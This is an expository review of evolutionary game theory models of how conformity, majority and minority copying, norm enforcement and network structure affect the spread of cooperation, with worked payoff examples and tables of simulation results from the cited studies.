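Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, reached a negative verdict on conformity with a different model. Their population has infinitely many groups of equal size. After people have helped each other or not, the groups dissolve, people from the whole population have children together, and the children form new groups at random. Some children keep the behaviour they inherited from their parents, while others adopt one from their new group according to a copying rule. A person who sees a share x of helpers in her group becomes a helper with probability

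xᵅ / (xᵅ + (1 − x)ᵅ).

When α is 1, copying is proportional. Lehmann and Feldman used a strong bias, α = 5, for majority copying. With this value, a learner in a group of five with two helpers becomes a helper with probability 0.12, instead of 0.4 under proportional copying. With only one helper, the probability is 0.001 instead of 0.2.

They simulated groups of five in which help was worth 100 times what the helper gave up. At the start, 20% of people were helpers and 20% used the copying rule. Helping disappeared under majority copying but took over the population under proportional copying, with everything else the same. Proportional copying favours neither behaviour, but it makes members of a small group more alike than chance alone would, so helpers receive more help than others do. Majority copying can make group members even more alike, but while helpers are rare, it mostly turns them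 into defectors.

Lehmann and Feldman also tried α = −5, which makes people prefer whatever is less common. Helping started at 1% and spread very quickly, but it declined later. By then, people who copied the minority were declining relative to those who kept their parents' behaviour.

Copying a leader worked best in the paper's analysis. One randomly chosen member of each group becomes the leader, and everyone using the rule copies that person's behaviour. If a share τ of the population uses it, the chance that two members of a large group have both copied the leader is τ². This chance acts as m in the condition mb > c, however large the group is. With 60% copying the leader, m is 0.36, so the benefit of help has to be more than about 2.8 times its cost. Copying a leader makes groups uniform, as majority copying does, but it doesn't put helpers at a disadvantage when they are rare, because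 a helper is as likely to become leader as anyone else.

Boyd and colleagues replied that this model rules out their explanation from the start, because its groups break up in every generation and none stays cooperative long enough to outcompete another, however strong conformity is. They made a similar objection to *Cultural transmission can inhibit the evolution of altruistic helping*, another 2008 study, which compared cultural with genetic inheritance. Its main model assumes that cultural learning is weak relative to migration, and that altruists do worse than others in every group. Boyd and colleagues agree that such altruism would not spread in their own models, which require each norm to be stable where it is common.

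They think the disagreement is about the facts of human life, not about logic. The conclusion for majority copying is narrower than either side's general claims. Such copying can help cooperation through group competition when groups persist, some of them are already cooperative, and whole groups compete. It hinders cooperation when cooperators are rare and have to spread on their own.

### Enforcement instead of conformity

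Even when groups last and few people migrate between them, a bias shared across groups may gradually make their habits more alike. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, studied groups whose members choose a value along a range, such as how much to contribute to a public good. Learners conform to what they see around them, but the shared bias also influences their choices. If people everywhere lean slightly towards small contributions, each generation moves a little in that direction. Conformity makes a group's members more alike but doesn't keep the group at its current value, so all groups end up at the value the shared bias favours.

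In this model, copying successful people can keep groups different from one another only if different values work best in different environments. Each group then settles somewhere between the value that works best locally and the one people are inclined to choose. Groups in similar environments would still converge.

Manning and colleagues produced lasting differences between groups by adding norm reinforcement, which covers punishment, reward and any other advantage of following local norms. In the model, people do better if their behaviour is typical of their own group and sets it apart from other groups. Similar groups then diverge, and each settles on its own value unless the shared bias is very strong. The differences are easier to maintain with more groups.

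They also point out that researchers have found conformity in birds, fruit flies and non-human primates, but lasting differences between groups are rare in other species. Third-party enforcement of norms seems almost unique to humans, which makes it a better candidate than conformity for explaining why human groups stay so different.

The reinforced behaviours in the model are markers of group membership, such as clothing or a way of speaking. A marker is useful because it distinguishes one group from another, but the benefits of cooperation do not in general depend on that distinction. For behaviours that are neither markers nor useful in the local environment, Manning and colleagues expect all groups to converge on the shared bias despite reinforcement. Their results therefore weaken the case for conformity as the main source of group differences, but they do not show that enforcement preserves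 cooperative norms in particular. They also fit the version of the group argument that relies on punishment better than the version that relies on majority copying alone.

Field evidence supports the idea that cultural groups compete, but it does not show how the groups stay different. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) interviewed 759 people from nine clans in four pastoral ethnic groups in Kenya. People were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups the more similar the two groups' cultures were. This is expected if competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation, but it would be true whether majority copying, punishment or something else had kept the cultures apart. Smith (2020), reviewing the field in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups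 compete but finds it unclear whether the process depends on conformism.

### Conformity that evolved for other reasons

People may conform in social dilemmas because conformity is useful elsewhere. Henrich and Boyd argued in 1998, for example, that it helps people find good behaviour in changing environments. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated what happens when people tend to conform before they face a problem of cooperation.

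The simulated people live in groups of 16 and play 40 rounds of a social dilemma, in which they can cooperate, punish defectors, do both or do neither. Each person weighs her own payoff against a moral norm and against what others in her group do. Her genes determine how much weight she gives to the norm and how much to the others' behavior. More cooperative groups leave more descendants, and within each group, people with higher payoffs leave more descendants. Half of each group's members move to other groups in every generation.

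When people started with almost no tendency to conform, conformity did not evolve, and cooperation appeared only if the moral norm encouraged punishment strongly enough compared with cooperation. When people started by giving an average weight of 0.3 to what others do, cooperation evolved under many more norms. For one norm that strongly encouraged cooperation and moderately encouraged punishment, the share of cooperators rose from about 3% to more than 70%. Even with a norm that encouraged neither, about 60% of people cooperated.

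Conformity often supported cooperation only for a time. In a typical run, cooperative groups formed with hardly any punishment because their members followed one another. Over many generations, people who had internalised the norm of punishing defectors became more common, and the tendency to conform declined. Cooperation dropped to about 50% during this change, then rose again with the support of punishment. In other runs, mainly those where the norm only weakly encouraged punishment, conformity remained the basis of cooperation. Societies that relied on punishment cooperated more on average, and their cooperative groups were more stable than those that relied on conformity. Kido and Takezawa therefore see conformity as a scaffold for punishment, whereas in Henrich and Boyd's account majority copying continues to support punishment after cooperation is established.

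"Conformity" in this model is a preference for doing what others do, which people weigh against other motives, so it is closer to the second game than to Boyd and Richerson's copying rule. The result also depends on each generation starting with random strategies. Cooperators therefore don't start as rare outsiders in groups of defectors, and new differences between groups form every generation despite heavy migration. When Kido and Takezawa had children start with their parents' strategies instead, conformity prevented cooperation from emerging once defection had become stable.

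## Majority copying on networks

Cooperators can also end up among other cooperators because people deal with the same few neighbours again and again. On a network, each player plays with and copies only the players she is linked to. Copying makes neighbours alike, so cooperators form clusters in which they mostly help one another. Researchers call it network reciprocity when cooperators survive this way. It requires neither kinship nor separate groups.

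### Clusters on a grid

As an example, suppose everyone on a large square grid plays the donation game with four neighbours, and cooperators fill the left half and defectors the right. With b = 4 and c = 2, a cooperator at the border receives 12 from her three cooperating neighbours and loses 8 by helping all four, so she earns 4. The defector opposite her has one cooperating neighbour and also earns 4. In a well-mixed population, he would earn 8 more than she does over four games. He loses that advantage here because three-quarters of her neighbours cooperate and only a quarter of his do. The difference, one-half, takes the place of m in the condition mb > c, and here mb equals c. If b were slightly larger, border cooperators would earn more than border defectors, and success copying would move the border to the right.

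This holds only while the border is straight. A defector one square inside the cooperators' half has three cooperating neighbours and earns 12, while a cooperator one square inside the defectors' half has only one and loses 4. A ragged border therefore gives defectors more people to exploit, and borders become ragged when players copy others based on success alone.

Many network studies simplify the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, and all other payoffs are zero. T is above 1 and measures the temptation to defect. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, simulated this game on grids that typically had between 10,000 and 100,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. When everyone copied success, cooperators made up at most 64% of the population, and they disappeared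 once T exceeded 1.037. Clustering on the grid therefore helped cooperators, but only when the temptation to defect was small. In the donation game, this benefit of clustering, called network reciprocity, could hardly sustain any cooperation on its own.

### Smoother borders

Szolnoki and Perc then turned some randomly chosen players into majority copiers. The rest compared payoffs with a random neighbour, using the same pairwise rule as in the groups of 30 but responding ten times as sharply (β = 10). A majority copier whose neighbours split three to one almost always adopts the majority's strategy. If they split two to two, the copier changes strategy half the time. This rule is close to the strongest bias in Boyd and Richerson's model (D = 1).

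With enough majority copiers, cooperators dominated the grid up to a temptation to defect (T) of about 1.5. The donation game gave similar results. In one simulation with 81% majority copiers and T = 1.45, defectors spread quickly at first and left only a small cluster of cooperators, but this cluster then grew until nearly everyone cooperated.

Majority copiers help by straightening the border. One who sticks out into the other side's territory has three neighbours who behave differently, so she switches and the bump disappears. One on a straight stretch has three neighbours like herself and does not switch, whereas a minority copier in her place would tend to. Szolnoki and Perc compare the effect to surface tension, which pulls a drop of water into a smooth shape.

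Smooth borders alone favour neither side, because clusters of defectors become just as smooth. The remaining success copiers determine which way the border moves. Szolnoki and Perc analysed the case where success copiers are rare and most changes take place at steps in the border, where one row of cooperators reaches one square further than the next.

- A defector in the corner of the step has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T. One of those neighbours has three cooperating neighbours of her own and earns 3, which is 3 − 2T more than he does.
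- The cooperator at the tip of the step earns 2. The defector in the corner earns 2T, which is 2T − 2 more than she does.

The defector is more likely to switch than the cooperator if 3 − 2T > 2T − 2, which means T < 1.25. The border then moves in the cooperators' favour even though a defector earns up to 25% more from each cooperating partner than a cooperator does. This estimate covers only the most common moves, and in the full simulations cooperators could persist at higher temptations.

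With too many majority copiers, the outcome depends on chance. If everyone copies the majority, payoffs have no effect, and the grid is equally likely to end up with only cooperators or only defectors. At intermediate temptations, average cooperation therefore rises as majority copiers become more common and then falls back towards 50%. Cooperation is still far more common on the grid than in a well-mixed population. According to Szolnoki and Perc, defectors take over a well-mixed population if fewer than half of the players are majority copiers. If more than half are, the majority copiers all end up with the same strategy, which depends on chance, and the success copiers defect. With 81% majority copiers, average cooperation would be about 40%, compared with nearly 100% on the grid in the example above.

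*Enhancement of cooperation through conformity-driven reproductive ability* (Yang and Tian, 2018) supports the explanation based on borders with a different model. All players copied successful players, but they were more willing to copy a strategy that was popular in their neighbourhood. The simulations started with cooperators on one half of a grid and defectors on the other, with T = 1.05. When popularity had little effect on copying, the border became ragged and defectors broke up the cooperators' territory, but when it had a moderate effect, the border stayed smooth and cooperators advanced.

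When players refused to copy a strategy that most of their neighbours did not use, neither strategy spread much. A player on a straight border between cooperators and defectors has three neighbours who share her strategy, so she will not copy the other side, however much it earns. In Yang and Tian's moderate case, a border defector still has about a 3% chance of copying a cooperator who earns much more, while a border cooperator almost never copies a defector who earns less. Cooperation thus spreads best when players lean towards the majority but still sometimes copy a successful neighbour in the minority.

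### Local majorities

In a well-mixed population, majority copying works against cooperators whenever they are in the minority. On a network, a strategy that most players don't use can still be the majority in some neighbourhoods. If 40% of the players on a grid cooperate, scattered at random, about 18% of players have at least three cooperators among their four neighbours. Majority copying turns these players into cooperators or keeps them cooperating, which creates small clusters that can grow if payoffs favour them.

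Peña and colleagues found this advantage on rings of 10,000 players, each linked to their nearest neighbours on either side. At each step, every player copied the majority with the same probability and otherwise copied success, so no one specialised in either rule. When each player had eight neighbours, more majority copying generally meant more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even if cooperators started in the minority.

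The effect of majority copying also depends on the number of neighbours, because a player with many neighbours sees a group closer to the whole population. In the snowdrift game, clustering by itself often reduces cooperation. Majority copying raised cooperation at practically all cost-to-benefit ratios when players had four neighbours, but with eight it did so only when the ratio was low enough, which is closer to the well-mixed result.

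Local clustering does not always make majority copying help cooperators. Javarone, Antonioni and Caravelli (2018), in *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, studied a public goods game on a grid, where each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Without majority copiers, cooperators died out when the synergy factor r was below about 3.74 and took over when it was above 5.49. Between these values, both strategies survived.

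Majority copiers narrowed this middle range, mostly in the cooperators' favour. When 80% of players copied the majority, full cooperation required a synergy factor of only about 4. But at a synergy factor of 3.75, where cooperators could otherwise barely survive, defectors took over if between 20% and 70% of players were majority copiers. Cooperators are scarce at that synergy factor, so they disappear when majority copying smooths the pattern of strategies. When more than about 92% of players copied the majority, either strategy could win, even at synergy factors of 4 and 5.25.

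### Hubs

Everyone on a grid or ring has the same number of neighbours, but in real social networks the number often varies. Modellers represent this with scale-free networks, in which most members have few links and a few members, the hubs, have very many. They commonly build these networks by adding members one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to link to members who already have many links.

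If players copy success, hubs usually help cooperation because they play more games and so earn higher total payoffs. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, and T is 1.35. She earns 25 if she cooperates and about 34 if she defects. A neighbour with four links can earn at most 5.4. The neighbours therefore tend to copy the hub, who has little reason to copy them.

A defecting hub harms herself when her neighbours copy her, because she then has fewer cooperators to exploit. If only five are left, she earns 6.75, and she may copy a cooperating neighbour who earns 8 from eight cooperating partners. A cooperating hub gains from being copied, and she earns 50 once all her neighbours cooperate. Hubs therefore tend to become cooperators and stay that way. Peña and colleagues followed one defecting hub as the share of cooperators among her neighbours fell from about half to about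 30%. She then switched to cooperation, and her neighbours followed.

Under majority copying, hubs can be influenced by neighbours who would otherwise copy them. A hub that copies success ignores a defecting neighbour with a small payoff, but a hub that copies the majority may defect if most of its neighbours do. This is dangerous for cooperation early on, because defectors usually spread before clusters of cooperators form.

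Even when players rarely copy the majority, a cooperating hub runs a considerable risk of switching to defection. In Peña and colleagues' model, a player copying by frequency picks a random neighbour. If that neighbour's strategy is in the majority, she adopts it with a probability equal to the difference between the two strategies' shares among her neighbours. Suppose a tenth of all copying follows the majority and 60% of a cooperating hub's neighbours defect. She then has a 1.2% chance of switching to defection at each step, and about a 70% chance of doing so within 100 steps if the shares stay the same. In one of their simulations at this rate of majority copying, the best-connected hub switched to defection at around the hundredth step, and soon afterwards no cooperators remained around her.

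When players copied only success on scale-free networks with eight links on average and T = 1.35, cooperation rose slowly to about 90%. When some of the copying followed the majority instead, populations quickly reached full cooperation or full defection. If at least a fifth of copying followed the majority, average cooperation on these networks was no longer much higher than on rings. The starting share of cooperators also became very important, and raising it from 45% to 55% could reverse the outcome.

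Peña and colleagues found that majority copying hinders cooperation on scale-free networks only under some conditions, a qualification missing from their paper's title. When players had four links on average and less than 30% of copying followed the majority, majority copying helped cooperation at every temptation to defect they tried. Otherwise, it did no harm when the temptation was small but reduced cooperation when the temptation was larger. It became harmful at a lower temptation in populations with more links and more majority copying.

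Szolnoki and Perc also tested scale-free networks and found that majority copiers had a negligible or slightly negative effect when total payoffs counted. In their explanation, a defector at a hub normally loses her income and switches to cooperation, but if she copies the majority, she almost never switches because her neighbors are defecting too. Majority copying can therefore turn cooperating hubs into defectors and keep defecting hubs from becoming cooperators.

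The result changes if players compare average payoffs per link instead of total payoffs. Critics proposed averages because using totals assumes that people can keep any number of links without reducing their payoffs. With averages, hubs no longer earn more just because they play more games, and success copying alone supports about as much cooperation as on a grid. Szolnoki and Perc found that, under this rule, majority copiers raised cooperation on scale-free networks too. Majority copying damages cooperation most where hubs' large payoffs had been supporting it, because there is more cooperation to lose.

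### Who should follow the majority

If the trouble comes from hubs who follow their neighbours, it should matter which players copy the majority. In *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, Szolnoki and Perc (2016) used average payoffs per link to compare choosing these players at random, favouring those with many links, and favouring those with few.

Cooperation was highest when the majority copiers were mainly players with few links. When they were mainly hubs, nearly all the benefit of majority copying disappeared, leaving only the rise towards 50% that occurs anyway as payoffs stop mattering. Choosing players by a measure of influence that also takes account of their neighbours' links gave the same result.

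A player with many links (a hub) who copies successful players can search for a better strategy, and neighbours who copy the majority then all adopt it. This produces large competing clusters, and clusters of cooperators earn more than clusters of defectors. If the roles are reversed, the players who copy success have too few links to spread the strategies they find, and the hubs wait for a majority to form.

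The pattern also appeared on random networks, where differences in the number of links are smaller. On a grid, where everyone has four neighbours, Szolnoki and Perc instead made some players more likely to be copied than others. Cooperation was again higher when the less influential players followed the majority, except when majority copiers were so rare or so common that it mattered little which players they were.

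This helps to reconcile their results with those of Peña and colleagues, whose players all used the same mixture of rules. Hubs in that model followed the majority as often as anyone else, which is worse for cooperation than when only players with few links do so. These simulations cannot show whether real hubs follow the majority less than other people do.

### Three networks compared

Results could differ between studies because of the games or copying rules as well as the networks, but Manfredi and colleagues changed only the network. Their 1,000 players had four links each on average and played public goods games in their own neighbourhood and in each neighbour's. Half cooperated at the start. The researchers averaged the results over 300 simulations for each combination of settings.

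The first network was a ring. The second was a small-world network, a ring in which 5% of the links had been moved at random, so that a few connected distant players. The third was scale-free.

In this model, a learner picks a random neighbour and copies her with a probability that has two parts. One part depends on how much more the neighbour earns and is zero if she earns less. The other is the share of the learner's neighbourhood, including the learner herself, that uses the neighbour's strategy. Each player has her own fixed weights for the two parts, which Manfredi and colleagues drew at random so that the average weight on payoffs was 91%, 50% or 9%.

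The second part looks like proportional copying, but it favours the majority because a strategy's popularity counts twice. A common strategy is more likely to belong to the neighbour whom the learner picks, and the learner is then more likely to copy it. Take a learner with four neighbours who gives payoffs no weight. If j of her neighbours differ from her, she picks one of them with probability j/4 and copies that neighbour with probability j/5. She therefore switches with probability

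j²/20,

which is 5% if one neighbour differs from her and 45% if three do. In a large well-mixed population, the share of cooperators would change exactly as in Boyd and Richerson's simplest model with D = 0.6. If everyone observed k neighbours instead of four, D would be (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is one-third for two neighbours and 0.96 for 50. On a scale-free network, this rule therefore makes hubs the strongest majority copiers, which is the arrangement that Szolnoki and Perc found to be worst for cooperation.

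The table gives the average share of cooperators at the end.

| Network and synergy factor | Success copying only | 91% weight on payoffs | 50% weight on payoffs | 9% weight on payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, r = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring, r = 3 | 70% | 81% | 87% | 100% |
| Ring, r = 4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small-world, r = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small-world, r = 3 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
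| Small-world, r = 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Scale-free, r = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Scale-free, r = 3 | 70% | 68% | 33% | 43% |
| Scale-free, r = 4 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 49% |
| Scale-free, r = 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 54% |

On the ring, majority copying helped cooperation most at r = 3, where success copying alone sometimes led to full defection and sometimes to a large majority of cooperators. At r = 4, majority copying removed the last defectors. A lone defector takes part in five groups with four contributors each, so he earns 4r, or 16 at r = 4. The most successful cooperator he could copy earns 22r/5 − 5, or 12.6. He would never copy her for her payoff unless r were above 12.5. But four of the five people in his neighbourhood cooperate, so even a 9% weight on frequency gives him about a 7% chance of switching at each step.

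Moving a few links to turn the ring into a small-world network affected cooperation more than majority copying did. At r = 3, cooperation under success copying fell from 70% on the ring to 1% on the small-world network. Manfredi and colleagues attribute this to less compact clusters, which defectors can invade more easily. Majority copying could not make the clusters compact again, and mostly completed the shift towards cooperation or defection that success copying had begun. It reversed the outcome only when players gave payoffs very little weight, with cooperators taking over in a few simulations at r = 3 and defectors in a few at r = 4.

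The harm is clearest on the scale-free network. At r = 3, giving payoffs and frequency equal weight cut cooperation from 70% to 33%. Every simulation with majority copying ended with all players cooperating or all defecting, so 33% is the proportion of populations that became fully cooperative. A weight of 9% on frequency made hardly any difference, which agrees with Peña and colleagues' finding that a little majority copying does no harm on sparse scale-free networks.

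The last column of the table also shows that payoffs affected cooperation much more on the ring than on the scale-free network. When players gave payoffs a weight of only 9%, raising r from 2 to 3 still took the ring from no cooperation to full cooperation. On the scale-free network, raising r from 2 to 5 increased the chance of full cooperation only from 20% to 54%. The difference is probably due to how quickly one strategy can take over. On a ring, clusters of cooperators and defectors can last a long time, and even a weak response to payoffs gradually moves their borders in one direction. On a scale-free network, hubs connect the whole population, so one strategy may take over before small payoff differences have had much effect.

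Majority copying can help cooperators on a scale-free network when the game is very unfavourable to them. At r = 2, a fifth of the populations became cooperative when players gave payoffs little weight, while none did under success copying. But this was a by-product of players largely ignoring payoffs, which also made cooperation fail in nearly half of the populations at r = 5.

### When people pay little attention to payoffs

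Longhao Lin, Chengrui Li and Xiaojie Chen studied a prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs only slightly influence copying. Individuals follow the majority instead of payoffs with some probability. According to AIP's *Mixed update rules point to the dynamics of cooperation in simulated populations* (2025), a stable number of cooperators survives even if individuals rarely follow the majority. The share of cooperators rises with the probability of following the majority, whatever the benefit of cooperating.

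A lasting mixture is surprising because majority copying usually drives a population towards uniformity. The mixture may last because people in the model also respond weakly to frequencies. Under a rule like the one Szolnoki and Perc used, a player with a very weak response would change her strategy about half the time, whatever her neighbours did. That would pull any population towards an even split and help rare cooperators for reasons unrelated to majorities. Lin, Li and Chen derived their results with equations for averages and for pairs of neighbours. Peña and colleagues warn that such approximations work poorly on networks with hubs, so the finding does not contradict the harm seen on those networks.

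A more basic objection is that networks help cooperation only if people pay attention to their neighbours' payoffs. Clusters of cooperators grow because defectors at the edge see that cooperators earn more. Proportional copiers ignore payoffs, so they have no reason to prefer cooperation on a network. Players who choose their best reply in the donation game defect on every network. In large experiments, people playing a prisoner's dilemma on networks did not seem to base their decisions on their neighbours' payoffs, and the shape of the network did not affect how much they cooperated.

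Majority copying alone does not answer this objection. A grid on which everyone copies the majority is as likely to end in defection as in cooperation, because straight borders between cooperators and defectors do not tend to move either way. But Szolnoki and Perc's results show that cooperation can spread even when most people ignore payoffs. In their simulation with a temptation of 1.45, it spread to nearly everyone although only 19% of players copied success. The objection is therefore decisive if nobody compares payoffs with neighbours but much weaker if a minority does.

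Whether cooperation spreads also depends on how success influences copying. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) compared two rules on networks where everyone has the same number of links. Under the first, a randomly chosen player copies a neighbour, and is more likely to copy a successful one. Under the second, successful players anywhere in the population are more likely to pass on their strategy, and each passes it to a random neighbour. When payoffs only weakly influence copying, the first rule can favour cooperation, but the second never does, however the cooperators are arranged, including in clusters.

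People might instead learn from their own payoffs. In *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed majority copiers on a grid with players who ignore their neighbours' earnings. These players keep a running estimate of how well each choice has worked for them and usually pick the one with the highest estimate. Players can defect, cooperate, or cooperate and pay 0.1 to fine each defecting neighbour 0.5.

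Without majority copiers, cooperators outnumbered defectors up to a temptation of about 1.2. This limit was about 1.6 with 40% majority copiers and about 1.3 with 80%. Majority copiers formed the core of clusters, and the other players around the edge expanded the clusters with the help of punishment. When majority copiers became too common, punishers gathered in their own clusters, where they had few defectors to punish. Total cooperation, including punishers, was then lower than at any other share of majority copiers.

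Majority copying can therefore support cooperation on a grid even if nobody compares payoffs with neighbours, as long as something else makes defection unattractive. In Fan and colleagues' model, the fine does this, at least partly. Without punishment, defecting never gives a lower payoff than cooperating against the same neighbours, so players who learn only from their own payoffs have much less reason to extend a cluster of cooperators.

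## Minority copying on networks

Majority copying helps cooperators on a grid by keeping their clusters compact. Minority copying works against clusters, because a player in the middle of a cluster has only neighbours like herself. It may therefore remove the advantage that networks give to cooperators, depending on the shape of the network and on how payoffs influence who switches.

In the simplest case, players ignore payoffs. Each player switches strategy if more than half of her neighbours share hers, and otherwise keeps it. In effect she is an anti-coordinator with a threshold of one-half, although in a social dilemma this rule does not maximise her payoff.

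This local minority rule differs from minority copying in Boyd and Richerson's sense because it can introduce a strategy that no neighbour plays. For example, a player whose neighbours all defect starts to cooperate. Neither universal cooperation nor universal defection can last under this rule, so cooperation can return after it has disappeared. Both states are permanent under ordinary imitation, as in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026).

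### Why switching stops

Suppose that players switch one at a time. Call a link "like" if the two players it joins use the same strategy. A player with k neighbours, s of whom share her strategy, switches only if s is greater than k/2. Her s like links then become unlike, and her other k − s links become like. No other link in the network changes, so the total number of like links changes by

(k − s) − s = k − 2s,

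which is negative whenever she switches. If three of her four neighbours share her strategy, for example, the total falls by two. It is a whole number, so each switch lowers it by at least one, and it can't fall below zero. Switching must therefore stop, after at most as many switches as there are links.

The population is then at rest, but the number of like links may still be higher than necessary. One example is a ring of six players in the order cooperator, cooperator, defector, cooperator, cooperator, defector. Each cooperator has one neighbour of each kind and each defector has two cooperating neighbours, so nobody switches. Two links still join cooperators, while a ring of alternating strategies would have no like links.

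Cao and Yang (2012), in *A note on anti-coordination and social interactions*, describe the same idea in Yann Bramoullé's 2007 model, where players on a network choose their best reply in an anti-coordination game. A "frustration function" adds up the links between players who make the same choice, weighted by what the players lose from them. With the snowdrift payoffs used earlier (b = 4 and c = 2), a link between two defectors counts twice as much as one between two cooperators. The population stops changing when no single player's switch can lower the total. Finding the lowest possible total is much harder. When both kinds of link count equally, it is the same as the MAX-CUT problem, which no known fast method can solve on every network.

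When players have different thresholds, counting like links is not enough, because a switch can increase them. Suppose a driver in the snowdrift game has a threshold of two-thirds and five neighbours, three of whom shovel. Fewer than two-thirds of her neighbours are shovelling, so she starts too, and her like links increase from two to three. In *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023) solve this by adding, for each player, the number of neighbours who must use the other strategy for her to adopt her present one. This driver needs at least four shovelling neighbours to stay in her car and at least two idle ones to shovel. She therefore contributes 2 + 4 = 6 to the total before she switches and 3 + 2 = 5 afterwards. Every switch lowers the total by at least one, and the total never exceeds three times the number of links, so the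 number of switches is again limited.

*Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions* (Ramazi, Riehl and Cao, 2016) proves that a network made up only of anti-coordinators, or only of coordinators, almost surely reaches a state in which everyone is satisfied with their choice. This holds for every network and every set of thresholds, whether players move one at a time or some of them move together. Lasting cycles must therefore have another cause, such as imitation or the presence of both types in one population.

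The result also depends on players looking only at their neighbours. If two linked players also count themselves, and each cooperates whenever at least one of the two is defecting, they never settle. When both cooperate, the next to move defects, and at her following turn her own defection makes her cooperate again. Qiu and colleagues examined 20,000 small test cases, each with 20 players. When players ignored their own strategy, every case had at least one state in which no player would switch, and the average was about seven such states. When players counted themselves, only 710 cases had any.

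### When everyone switches at once

The proof fails if all players switch at the same moment, because two neighbours with the same strategy who both switch will still match. Suppose six of ten people cooperate and everyone is linked to everyone else. Each cooperator shares her strategy with five of her nine neighbours, so all six cooperators switch. Each defector shares his with only three, so the defectors don't switch. All ten now defect, and from then on they alternate between all cooperating and all defecting. Only a starting split of five cooperators and five defectors avoids this.

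Such flipping can also occur in groups that are not fully connected. Kochemazov and Semenov (2014), in *Using Synchronous Boolean Networks to Model Several Phenomena of Collective Behavior*, studied networks with members who become inactive when enough of their neighbours are active, and otherwise become active. If all members follow this rule, start inactive and always update at the same time, they alternate between all being inactive and all being active.

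Over time, half of all choices in the flipping group are cooperative, the same share as in a group at rest with five cooperators. But cooperation in the flipping group is unsteady. A service that needs at least three contributors in every period is always available to the resting group but is available to the flipping group only half the time.

Anti-coordinators who all move at the same time always end up either at rest or alternating between two states. Qiu and colleagues proved that this happens within 8m − 2n steps, where m is the number of links and n the number of players. In practice the players need far fewer. On one network of 10,000 players and 90,000 links, the limit is 700,000 steps, but players who ignored their own strategy needed about 13 on average. On three real social networks with about 18,000 to 28,000 members, the averages were between 7 and 14.

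The overshooting in well-mixed populations with five or more role models has a similar cause. Everyone responds to the same majority before anyone can see how the others have responded. On a network, having some players move before others is enough to avoid this, because Ramazi and colleagues' theorem also covers partly simultaneous moves.

### How the network limits cooperation

The local minority rule treats cooperation and defection alike, but it does not always leave half the population cooperating. How far the share of cooperators can be from one-half depends on the network.

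In a fully connected group of even size, the only state of rest is an even split. If six of ten people cooperate, any cooperator who gets the chance will switch. An odd-sized group can't split evenly, so a group of 11 can rest with either five or six cooperators.

On a ring, each player has two neighbours, so she switches only if both share her strategy. Once players stop switching, there can be no three cooperators or three defectors in a row. The share of cooperators on a long ring therefore ranges from one-third, when single cooperators alternate with pairs of defectors, to two-thirds, when single defectors alternate with pairs of cooperators. If drivers on a ring follow their payoffs in the snowdrift game above, the share who cooperate ends up between one-half and two-thirds, because a driver stays in her car only if both neighbours shovel.

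The most extreme example is a star, where one hub is linked to ten players, called leaves. A leaf's only neighbour is the hub, so a leaf is at rest only if its strategy is the opposite of the hub's. This leaves two possible outcomes. Either the hub cooperates alone, which makes 1 cooperator in 11, or all ten leaves cooperate and the hub defects, which makes 10 in 11.

The state a population reaches depends on where it starts and the order in which players move. In the next table, everyone cooperates at first and players get their turns at random, one at a time.

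| Network | Possible shares of cooperators at rest | Average share reached from full cooperation | Average number of switches per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected group of ten | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Long ring | 33% to 67% | 57% | 0.43 |
| Star with ten leaves | 9% or 91% | 46% | 0.70 |

If everyone on the ring cooperates at first, a player who switches to defecting never has a reason to switch back, because both her neighbours then keep cooperating. More players defect until no three cooperators stand in a row, when the share of defectors is (1 − e⁻²)/2, or about 43%. If everyone defects at first, the same process produces 43% cooperators. The final share of cooperators on the ring therefore depends on the starting point, unlike in a fully connected group of even size.

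On the star, the outcome depends on when the hub first gets a turn. If fewer than five leaves have defected by then, more than half of the hub's neighbours still cooperate, so the hub defects and any leaves that had defected return to cooperation. If five or more have defected, the hub keeps cooperating and all the leaves eventually defect. The probability that the hub defects is 5/11.

The hub alone gives as much help as the 10 leaves together, because it has as many links as all of them combined, so the contrast between 1 in 11 and 10 in 11 cooperating overstates the difference in help. In a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2, a hub that cooperates alone loses 20 while each leaf gains 4. If only the leaves cooperate, the hub gains 40 while each leaf loses 2. The total payoff is 20 in both cases, half of what the star would earn if everyone cooperated.

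A similar limit applies to every network if we count each player once for each of her links. At rest, at least half of the cooperators' links lead to defectors, so the cooperators' count is at most twice the defectors' count. The same argument applies to defectors, so cooperators make up between one-third and two-thirds of the total count. A population at rest in the donation game therefore earns between one-third and two-thirds of what it would earn under full cooperation. The share of cooperators has the same limits where everyone has the same number of links, as on a ring or grid, but it can fall outside them on some networks where the number varies.

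The networks on which every player can differ from all her neighbours are the bipartite ones, whose members fall into two groups with links only between the groups. Examples are stars, rings of even length and grids that can be coloured like a chessboard. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *The dual problems of coordination and anti-coordination on random bipartite graphs*, proved that on such networks differing from one's neighbours is exactly as hard as agreeing with them.

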